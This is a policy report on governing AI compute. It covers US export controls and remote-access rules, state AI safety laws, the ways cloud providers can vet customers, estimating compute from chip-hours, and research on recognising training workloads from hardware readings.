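Licenses and tests have similar limits. A US rule of January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) requires applicants for licenses to export certain advanced chips to list remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Russia and six other places. It also requires an independent laboratory to check each shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory confirms what the chips can do, and officials learn from the list who expects to use them. A license would show that officials accepted that transaction on the information they had, but it would be poor evidence about the same company's next project.

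### Approval in advance: the Data Center Validated End-User program

The US government has also tried to approve compute suppliers in advance. Its Validated End-User program already let approved companies in China and India receive certain controlled goods without a license for each shipment. In October 2024, BIS extended the program to data centers elsewhere, so that operators it trusted could get AI chips faster.

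Under the rule set out in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), applicants had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers, an account of any dealings with parties on US blacklists, and plans for cybersecurity, physical security and staff access. They also had to describe how much compute their end uses required. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would then examine the applicant's record of compliance with US export controls, its business relationships and its willingness to admit American inspectors. The host government had to give assurances about safe use of the technology.

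A successful applicant would receive a letter stating what it could import and on what conditions, which might include a cap on the computing power it supplied to entities of concern. Twice a year, it would report its chip inventory, compute use and customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security intended to publish the name and location of each approved data center in the export regulations, so a chip seller could easily have checked a buyer's claim to be approved.

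In January 2025, BIS split the program into a universal and a national version and added detailed guidelines. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* required either a "credible plan" to meet security standards or a "demonstrated track record" of meeting them. An accredited outside assessor had to attest each year that the data centers met federal security standards. New operators could therefore apply with only a plan, which meant officials had to judge a promise. Officials would have learned fairly soon from the yearly attestation whether the operator was keeping it.

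In May 2025, BIS told its staff not to enforce the January rule, but the law firm Pillsbury pointed out in June 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect. The rule of 19 November 2026 then removed the data center authorization, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Approval under the older program also depended on government policy, so companies could lose it without doing anything wrong. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) took units of Intel, Samsung and SK hynix off the list for China. Commerce presented the change as closing a loophole for foreign-owned chip plants.

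Approved-customer lists remain in use in the United Arab Emirates. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that a July 2026 rule allowed only approved entities to access AI chips there. The November rule requires a license for advanced chips going to the country but exempts transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities.

This sort of vetting suits a small number of operators who buy chips in bulk. It would be far too slow for the thousands of customers who rent them, though a provider could adopt the yearly attestation and the reports for its largest tenants. Approval of a data center is poor evidence about its tenants, so the operator still has to check them.

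### Documents that AI laws will produce

State laws are beginning to create safety records for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. A provider could ask a customer covered by these laws for the documents below.

| Law | What a provider could request | What it would show | What it would leave open |
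|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The published safety framework and reports on new models | How the developer claims to assess and limit catastrophic risks | Whether its assessments are sound and it follows its own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | The safety framework and proof of registration with the state | That the developer has made itself known to the state and published its approach | Whether anyone has examined its models |
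| Illinois SB 315 | An audit report or summary, from 2028 | What an auditor found at the time | Anything outside the audit's scope, and later changes |

None of these documents is a license to train a model. The audits could become the best evidence, since the other documents rely mainly on the developer's own account. Their value will depend on how independent the auditors are and what they can inspect.

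The California and New York laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. These reports are largely confidential, so a provider can't look up whether a customer has made any. It could ask the customer, but refusing developers who had reported incidents would give developers a reason not to report them.

The documents may also come too late, because a developer publishes its report on a new model around the time of release, while the provider has to decide whether to rent out the chips before training starts. Few customers will have such documents at all, since SB 53's fullest duties apply only to developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. For other customers, not having a safety framework isn't evidence of bad conduct.

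### Verified access to AI models

Companies that sell access to AI models already let some users do more than others. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring organizations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its advanced models. Early in 2026, it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets verified security professionals use capabilities that might also help attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, mainly so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also has a program for verifying security professionals whose legitimate work its safeguards would otherwise block.

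In these schemes, the company considers who the users are and what they want to do. It can then watch how they use the model and withdraw access if they abuse it. People who fail the check for the most sensitive uses can usually still get an ordinary version of a model.

A cloud provider could grade access in a similar way, but with less information. OpenAI and Anthropic can examine the requests that users send to their models and block individual dangerous ones. A provider that rents out chips usually can't see what customers run on them, so it can mainly vary how many chips a customer gets and for how long. The model companies don't solve the problem of sharing records either, because a user verified by OpenAI has to apply again at Anthropic.

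### Newcomers and namesakes

A start-up founded last month has no audits, payment history or official approvals. Providers can let such customers start small and raise their limits as they build a history, as Runpod does with spending. Low limits hinder a company that needs thousands of chips to train a large model more than a hacker who may need one server for an afternoon. A customer can also behave well until the limit rises, or buy an old account.

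For a large first order, a provider could borrow the idea of a credible plan from the Validated End-User guidelines. The customer would describe what it intends to train, how much compute it needs, who is paying and who is responsible. The provider could then at least compare actual use with the plan.

Blacklist checks can also flag an honest customer whose name is similar to a listed one. Matching software has to allow for different spellings, partly because Arabic and Chinese names can have several versions in the Latin alphabet. A simple program counts the letters it would have to change to turn one name into another. Turning Mohammed into Muhammad changes two of eight letters, so 75% agree. Turning Li Wei into Li Mei changes one of five, so 80% agree. Any cutoff that catches the first pair will also flag the second, even though the first may well be two spellings of one man's name and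 the second is probably two people. Better software considers how a name sounds and how common it is, but it still has to trade missed matches against false ones.

Staff can usually resolve a match by comparing other details. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) lists date of birth, passport number and nationality as the usual ones. The 2024 BIS proposal would not require providers to collect passport numbers or dates of birth. A provider that had inspected a passport could use the details printed on it, but one that had verified the customer another way might be unable to distinguish two people with the same name.

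OpenSanctions hopes that large language models will weigh context, such as investigators' notes, and dismiss false matches before a person has to read them. In tests, they have raised far fewer false alarms than conventional matching software but run thousands of times more slowly, so a provider could reserve them for doubtful cases. Staff would still need to review a sample of the dismissed matches, since otherwise nobody would notice when the model cleared someone who was on the list.

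### New names and old violations

Some blacklisted companies have kept trading by setting up new companies that are not on the list, according to Kelley Drye. BIS responded with the Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. Listed parties' holdings are added together, so stakes of 30% and 20% would reach the threshold. BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027.

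In the earlier example, suppose BIS put the Shenzhen parent, Yunqiao, on the Entity List. Every holding between Yunqiao and Larkfield is at least 50%, so the rule would cover Larkfield even though it isn't on any list itself. If BIS listed only Ms. Lin, who owns 40% of Yunqiao, the rule would not cover Larkfield, even if she made all the decisions. National Law Review notes that the rule depends on ownership, not control, and that it excludes US companies.

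An expelled customer can also return through a friend's company, so that the old and new accounts have no owner in common. The provider may still recognize the same payment card, phone number or pattern of logins. These links can mislead, because two unrelated customers may share an office network or employ the same contractor. Such a link justifies further questions but does not show that the new customer is the old one.

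Bad records should also expire, partly because a permanent record gives an offender more reason to hide behind a new company. MATCH removes merchants after five years. The Validated End-User guidelines set no time limit. Data center staff who had ever worked for the Chinese government or military were ineligible for unescorted access, so an engineer who had spent a year at a Chinese ministry at 22 could still be ineligible at 50.

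How long a provider holds past conduct against a customer should depend on how serious the conduct was and how strong the evidence is. A provider might remove an unpaid bill from the record once the customer settles it and drop an unproven complaint after a few months, but keep a confirmed attack on file for years. A Treasury sanction has to count for as long as it remains in force. The provider should also keep the evidence for as long as it acts on the record. If it deleted its identity records two years after an account closed, as the 2024 proposal would allow, but kept a note that the customer was abusive, it could keep refusing that customer without being able to show why.

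## Measuring what the customer does with the compute

A customer who passes every check in January may rent fifty times as many chips by June, or switch from running a small model to training a large one. Neither change would alter the passport or register entry that the provider checked at sign-up. To notice them, the provider has to keep watching how the customer uses the chips.

A cloud provider can measure much of what a customer does with the compute without reading the customer's code. Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six compute providers, describe several kinds of technical data it can use.

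| Data | Examples | What a provider could learn | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes |
| Readings from the cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Whether many chips are working on one task | Yes |
| Readings from each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | How much computing took place, and probably what kind | Some do |
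| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | What the customer is building | No |

Billing data is the crudest of these but the hardest for the customer to falsify, because the provider supplies the chips.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

A provider can turn a bill into an estimate of compute with one formula:

FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

The third term is there because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. An H100 can perform about 9.9×10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. If the customer achieves 40% of that, the total is:

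10,000 × 9.9×10^14 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1×10^25 FLOP

This is a little under a third of 10^26 FLOP, the compute threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and later in California's SB 53. To reach 10^26, the customer would have to rent the same chips for 292 days, or about 32,500 of them for 90 days. But the total is three times the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

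The provider can get the number of chips and the rental time in seconds from its own bill, and the chips' peak speed from the manufacturer. It has to estimate or measure the share of that peak the customer achieved, or assume 100%. Assuming 100% gives 7.7×10^25 FLOP here, so the customer can't have crossed 10^26 with 16-bit arithmetic. However, an H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would raise the upper limit to 1.5×10^26. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have trained large language models in 8-bit formats. To cross 10^26 this way, the customer would still need to achieve about 65% of the higher peak, which is more than large training runs usually reach.

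Heim and colleagues call the calculation from the bill a theoretical estimate. The provider would base an empirical estimate on the chips' own counts of completed instructions, the flow of data to and from memory, or the power draw. Even a perfect count would only set an upper limit on the compute that went into any one model, because customers also run experiments and abandon failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total use could be two to four times the compute used for training itself. If so, the customer in the example, who used 3.1×10^25 FLOP, might have trained a model with between 0.8×10^25 and 1.5×10^25 FLOP.

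The estimated number of chips needed to cross a compute threshold depends on the speed assumed for each chip. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s at 34% of peak. Their figure implies a peak speed of roughly 6.3×10^14 operations per second. At the chip speed used above, the formula gives about 38,000 chips. If a regulator told providers to look for customers with 60,000 chips, they would miss some who could cross the threshold with far fewer. A rule based on FLOP should therefore state what speed to assume for each chip.

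### The 2023 proposal by Egan and Heim

Egan and Heim wanted US cloud providers to thoroughly check only customers whose total compute would cross a threshold. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2×10^25 FLOP, so the customer in the example would cross that threshold after 58 days. Egan and Heim left open whether the scheme should also cover companies that train models on their own chips.

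The government would review the threshold regularly with industry. It might lower the threshold as training became more efficient, or raise it if society became better at handling the risks. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) also recommends a mechanism for updating any threshold, and warns against treating it as an end in itself.

For a customer above the threshold, the provider might have to obtain and verify:

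- the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, governing documents and tax number
- its directors, senior managers and board members
- the name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number of key staff and every beneficial owner
- the general purpose of the compute and, where relevant, details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it.

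This is more than the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would require, but that proposal covers every foreign account, while Egan and Heim had in mind a small number of companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on compute. They thought providers could run a light check on every customer and a full one on those above the threshold.

The provider would keep monitoring these customers for new contracts that take them over the threshold, and for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as training by a customer that had said it would only run a model. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without having completed the checks, the provider would cut off access.

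With a threshold of 10^26, the customer with 10,000 chips would trigger the warnings after 146 and 234 days, and the provider would have almost two months after the second warning to finish its checks. A customer with 100,000 chips would trigger the second warning on day 24 and cross the threshold less than six days later, which leaves very little time to trace an ownership chain like Larkfield's. Egan and Heim expect such cases to be rare, because customers usually negotiate such large orders with sales staff, who can start the checks before any chip is switched on. They also expect most customers to end up far below or far above the threshold.

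Providers would report customers who match a high-risk profile defined by the government. Possible signs include:

- a place on a sanctions or export-control list
- strong ties to a country of concern, which might show in the owners, the board, the IP addresses or large flows of data
- unclear sources of funding
- a request for far more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

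Providers would also record when they supplied or refused compute above the threshold.

The government could order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer who violates the scheme, and could fine providers that deliberately ignore it. Egan and Heim also wanted export rules to bar companies on the Entity List from renting compute above the threshold without a license. If the government made AI safety practices mandatory, providers could check for them before granting access. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, perhaps with rewards for whistleblowers.

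The case for penalties comes from banking. US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

The scheme relies mainly on chip-hours, so it needs little access to the customer's work. But chip-hours alone don't show whether a customer is training a model or running one for the public, and Egan and Heim admitted that a provider would struggle to verify a customer's answer.

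### Providers as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues proposed that providers use technical readings to check such statements. They also proposed wider duties for providers, including protecting customers' models from theft.

As a record keeper, the provider would store usage data and normally release it only when a law or warrant required it. As a verifier, it would compare the data with what the customer had declared. For example, a customer whose total exceeds the threshold might explain that it trained several small models. The provider could then check whether the chips had worked in several separate groups or as one. Spot checks might be enough for less risky customers, with continuous monitoring for the others. The provider could report customers only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, which would keep most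 usage data from the government.

As an enforcer, the provider might withhold the chips for a large training run until the customer proved it had notified the government. It could also slow or pause a suspicious workload. Heim and colleagues would keep enforcement separate from verification, because a government may have intelligence the provider lacks and some violations call for a penalty other than loss of access.

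A provider may have a financial interest in the customer it is supposed to check. Google trains models in its own data centers, and Amazon and Microsoft have close financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI. Heim and colleagues think such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and recommend government spot checks and protection for whistleblowers.

The verifying role depends on whether training looks different from other work. Heim and colleagues expected a very large training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication among the chips and little internet traffic. A public chatbot, by contrast, exchanges data with its users all day. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists similar signs and suggests that a provider could write rules based on them or train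 software to recognize them.

Heim and colleagues sketch how a provider might do this. It would first list the few hardware setups it offers that could train a frontier model, and collect readings from known workloads on each. It would then ask customers renting these setups what they plan to do, and run the software on readings from their workloads to check whether they match the stated plans. Staff would follow up on doubtful cases.

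### How well software recognizes training

When Heim and colleagues wrote, the best evidence came from a classifier that could distinguish AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. They doubted that it would do as well in a commercial data center. In such tests, researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a small number of hardware setups, whereas real customers use many kinds of software. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could lead to a report to a regulator.

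More recent tests come closer to what a provider needs. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they took nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Taking these readings does not noticeably slow the customer's work, and it does not reveal the customer's code or data.

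The software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. It was at least 99% accurate on types of GPU that were not in the data used to build it, probably because that data included the same programs running on other chips.

False alarms are a bigger problem than one might expect from the accuracy figure. The software judges short stretches of readings, typically 30 seconds long, and a 30-day month contains 86,400 of them. At a rate of 3.06%, it would raise about 2,600 false alarms a month for each chip that is only running a model. These would probably come mostly from a few programs that resemble training, so the software would flag some innocent customers constantly and others hardly ever. A provider would therefore have to judge a workload over days. It could also make the software flag fewer cases, though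 the software would then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari think most providers would prefer this trade-off.

The readings are also only as reliable as the software that reports them. Some customers rent "bare metal" machines, on which they control all the software and might be able to falsify the readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoids this problem by using a probe that clamps around the power cables of an H200 chip and picks up very fast changes in the current. Someone has to install the probe by hand, but a provider that runs its own data center can do that.

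Researchers recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were new to it. Training was easiest to recognize when the chip updated the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Power dips briefly during this step, and the step does not occur when a customer only runs a model.

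Both teams also tried to disguise training as other work, which slowed the training. Their detectors still caught most of the disguised training, but less than half in the worst cases.

Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight at once, far fewer than the tens of thousands in a frontier training run. Detection might be easier at that scale, because chips that train a model together exchange data in recognizable patterns. Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several GPUs was harder to hide than training on one.

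Reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to improve models after their initial training, may be harder to recognize. During this training, the model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, so the readings may look more like inference. Both tests used mostly more ordinary kinds of training.

### SB 1047 and the law that replaced it

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, appears to have been the first bill to require operators of computing clusters to check customers above a compute threshold. The duty would have applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which initially meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

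The operator would have had to collect the customer's identity, contact details, means and source of payment, and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have had to repeat the assessment each time the customer came back for that much compute. It would also have had to log the IP addresses and times of access, keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It would have needed the ability to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

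The bill defined a computing cluster as machines on a fast network with a combined peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. This is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or half as many at their 8-bit speed. But by the formula, about 32,500 H100s could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A customer could therefore have rented enough chips to train a covered model from an operator that had no duty to check its customers. Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold for requiring reports on large clusters, and Heim and colleagues noted that this threshold would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models.

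The bill's cost test could also have become a problem, because a fall in rental prices could have taken a model out of the bill's scope even though it used just as much compute. At 40% of peak, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours of H100 time, so the training would cost more than $100 million only if an hour cost more than about $1.43.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. This objection to the threshold would apply to almost any scheme that uses compute to decide whom to check.

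SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, nevertheless kept the 10^26 figure, along with incident reports, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the duties on cluster operators and the shutdown requirement. California therefore expects developers to count their own compute, and no cloud provider has to check the count. That count includes compute used for later fine-tuning, which a provider might never see if the developer did that work elsewhere.

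### Projects split among providers

A provider can fairly easily add up the compute a customer uses across accounts in its own data centers, but it can't see what the customer rents from other providers. A developer could therefore stay below the threshold at each provider while exceeding it in total.

Heim and colleagues consider it difficult to avoid the threshold by splitting a training run across providers. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it everywhere, and few providers have that much capacity. This is a good argument about very large training runs, but a run only slightly above the threshold could be split between two providers.

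*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that splitting a training workload has become more feasible because newer training methods let groups of chips exchange data less often. It is uncertain how likely anyone is to attempt this. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist are fairly optimistic that providers could notice workloads that a developer has split to avoid regulation. But Rahman and Tajdari point out that this depends on each provider being able to recognize training on its own machines.

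Providers would probably also have to share information with each other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes denying access as technically straightforward for a single provider, and coordination between providers as the real challenge. Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance on how much providers could share under antitrust law.

A developer could also move a half-trained model from one provider to the next. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate at which a customer uses compute as well as the total. A customer with 40,000 H100s is using compute fast enough to pass 10^26 FLOP within 90 days, even if it leaves after 30. A limit on the rate is also easier to apply, since the provider doesn't have to wait for the total to build up. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 uses such a limit, based on the chips' total processing performance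 (TPP).

### Capable models that need less compute

A fixed threshold catches less as training methods improve. Suppose better methods every year halve the compute needed for a given level of ability. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.3×10^25 in three years, and the customer in the earlier example could train two of them in 90 days without reaching the threshold. The government could lower the threshold, but a lower one would catch more customers whose models are ordinary by the standards of the time.

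Some kinds of training also add much more ability per FLOP than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI gave o1 additional training in reasoning, which probably took less than 10% of the compute used for GPT-4o's initial training. o1 did substantially better on tests of science and mathematics, whereas the same amount of extra initial training would have made almost no difference. A customer could add this sort of training to a model that somebody else has published, and the provider would see only the small amount of compute used for the addition.

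Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that this sometimes takes as much compute as a small training run, none of which counts toward a training threshold. The paper describes an emerging view that such thresholds are still useful for deciding whom to look at first but can't be the only safeguard. Egan and Heim similarly acknowledged in 2023 that some specialized models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons without needing much compute.

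### Encrypted workloads and innocent customers

Many recent chips offer confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's code and data so that the provider can't read them. The provider can still see how many chips the customer uses, for how long, and how much power they draw, so it can still apply the formula and probably still recognize training. But it might lose some of the detailed readings from inside the chip. If the remaining readings were ambiguous, the provider could not investigate further unless the customer agreed to use the same technology to prove what it was running.

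Many of the largest customers will have legitimate uses for their compute. A company that runs a popular chatbot on 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak would use 10^26 FLOP in 29 days without training anything. A weather service or a drug company might also use a lot of compute for simulations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* holds that power use alone can't distinguish such work from AI training. The results from Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that very fast power measurements might be able to, but the two teams measured different things, and a result from one chip may not hold for a whole data center.

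The provider should therefore ask a customer with a large total what it is using the compute for. The chatbot company could probably answer easily, by describing its service and letting the provider compare the traffic with its users' activity. A laboratory that spends months on confidential experiments would find this harder, even if each experiment is far below the threshold, because the evidence that would clear it is in the code and data that the provider has promised not to read.

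## How the US remote-access rule makes missing customer records a reason not to supply

Most of the checks described so far are voluntary for cloud providers, because the proposals to require them have not become law. The US government tried a less direct approach by placing requirements on companies that sell AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a seller to ask a foreign data center how it checks its customers. If the data center can't or won't answer, the seller has to presume that the shipment needs a license.

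The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Because it is an interim final rule, it is already binding, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule calls AI "super intelligence" throughout because of a recent executive order.

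### What needs a license

A seller needs a license if it knows that advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, are going to a foreign data center that gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. TPP (total processing performance) is the US export-control measure of a chip's speed, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule covers data centers anywhere outside the United States, so sellers have to ask the same questions whether they are shipping servers to Frankfurt or Johor.

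The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a permitted customer trains AI models for a restricted company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that merely providing models to a restricted company can be enough. Read literally, the rule could cover a Singapore start-up that rents a thousand chips and sells its chatbot to a bank in Shanghai. BIS may not intend to go that far, but a cautious data center operator would have to ask the start-up who its customers are.

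Assembling the servers abroad does not avoid the rule. US export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but sellers can't use that exemption if they have reason to know of a restricted use.

BIS will decide license applications for remote access case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on selling the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, which is to refuse by default. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to rent chips that it could not buy.

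The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for users of online shops and social media. The restricted company must use the compute only for this, and the system must not generate new text, images, video or software. Katten explains that the seller must also report the customer, the aggregate TPP and its own checks to BIS. A data center that sees only billing data and power readings would have trouble confirming that a customer runs nothing else on the chips.

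### The threshold in hardware

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Its higher speed with 8-bit numbers does not raise its TPP, because those numbers are half as long.

It takes 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, to exceed the threshold. National Law Review (2026) gives the same calculation for other hardware.

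| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Suppose a customer runs 758 H100s for a year at 40% of their peak speed. The FLOP formula gives:

758 × 9.9×10^14 × 0.40 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.5×10^24 FLOP

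This is about half of outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4, and less than a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP in California's SB 53. The customer with 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would have 13 times the threshold. The US rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than the few frontier developers Egan and Heim had in mind. One reason is that BIS also wants to prevent restricted companies from running advanced models, which can take far fewer chips than training them.

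The threshold limits the rate of computing, not the total, so renting 758 H100s for an afternoon may require the same license as renting them for a year.

The threshold is also low compared with earlier US policy. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has formally withdrawn, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license.

### Linked data centers and separate customers

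A restricted company could try to stay under the threshold by renting 400 H100s at one site and 400 at another. BIS therefore adds up the compute across linked data centers. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes these as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". If linked, the two sites would together supply 12.7 million TPP, so splitting the order would not avoid the license requirement.

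The connection between sites can be digital, so a large share of a global cloud provider's network could count as one data center. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted companies from the rest.

It is less clear whether an operator has to add up the compute of unrelated customers. Suppose 20 Chinese-owned start-ups rent 40 H100s each from the same data center. WilmerHale appears to read the rule as counting what restricted companies receive in total, in which case the 800 chips would exceed the threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the rule is unclear on this point. If WilmerHale's reading is correct, an operator might have to turn away the nineteenth start-up because of what the first 18 had rented.

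### What a seller has to know

In US export law, "knowledge" of something includes awareness that it is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). A seller may therefore have knowledge of a restricted use without having seen a contract with a Chinese company.

But sellers have generally been able to rely on what buyers tell them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Know your customer guidance*, an exporter who sees no red flags has no duty to verify or "go behind" the customer's statements, unless the export rules expressly require it. An exporter who does see a red flag must make inquiries. Under this standard, a seller could fairly comfortably supply a data center that volunteered nothing about its tenants, because it gave the seller no cause for suspicion.

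In its red-flag guidance of May 2025, BIS had already encouraged exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site could hold about 7,000 H100s, assuming very roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each, including its share of the server and cooling. The November 2026 threshold instead depends on how much compute restricted companies get, even if they use only a small part of the site.

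A January 2026 rule on limited chip sales to China came closer to the new approach. One of its license conditions, published in the Federal Register, required the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access. Export permission therefore already depended partly on how the buyer would check its users, but only for those sales.

### Missing records as a red flag

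The November rule extends this idea to data centers worldwide in Note 3 to the new license requirement (§ 744.24(a)(1)). BIS expects a seller to show that it lacks knowledge of a restricted use by obtaining enough information about the data center's customer checks and being able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether persons in Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers.

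If the data center's answer is adequate and reveals no restricted use above the threshold, the seller can keep it on file and ship without this license. If the data center won't or can't answer, the seller has a red flag that "presumptively" gives it knowledge. It then has to resolve the doubt before going ahead, get a license, or decline the order.

The presumption makes ignorance risky for the seller. Ordinarily, BIS would have to point to something that made the seller aware of a probable violation. Under Note 3, the missing information is enough to raise the presumption, and the seller then has to explain why it believed the shipment was allowed. This applies whether the data center was hiding a Chinese tenant, was protecting its customers' privacy, or had never asked its customers who owned them.

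The risk of losing chip supply can give a data center a stronger reason to keep customer records than a fine would. A Malaysian or Thai operator with no business in the United States might ignore an American penalty, but it would have trouble replacing American chips. This matters most to operators that are expanding. An operator that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose from a seller's questions, although it still needs a license if it gives restricted companies too much compute.

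BIS has not defined how much information is "sufficient". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes a seller collecting information about the data center's screening practices and procedures. Jones Day thinks the seller has to ask whether the data center's customers are restricted companies. A written procedure that names no tenants might satisfy the first reading. The second would require the results of the checks, and perhaps the tenants' names, which many data centers would not want to disclose to a chip seller. Because the wording allows both readings, cautious sellers will probably ask for the results.

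The note also covers more owners than the license requirement does. A license depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the customer checks must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control from a restricted country. The note sets no minimum share, unlike the 2024 proposal, which set 25 percent. Read literally, it would require an entry in the customer file for nearly every large listed company, since some of the company's shareholders probably live in China. BIS says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to National Law Review. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be treating a company that controls the customer as the customer's ultimate parent, even without majority ownership. If so, a founder's voting agreement could matter as much as share ownership.

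A red flag does not always require the seller to give up the sale. A data center with 500 H100s and no link to other sites can't exceed 12,000,000 TPP, whoever its customers are, so a reliable count of its chips should resolve the doubt under this part of the rule. For larger sites, the seller might accept a contract that caps the compute available to restricted companies and lets an auditor check compliance.

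It is also unclear how thoroughly a seller has to check what the data center operator tells it. A seller who receives a plausible but false list of the customers' owners probably lacks knowledge, as long as nothing else looks suspicious. An operator that admits it doesn't know who owns its customers could therefore find it harder to buy chips than one that forges the list convincingly.

### Larkfield's order under the new rule

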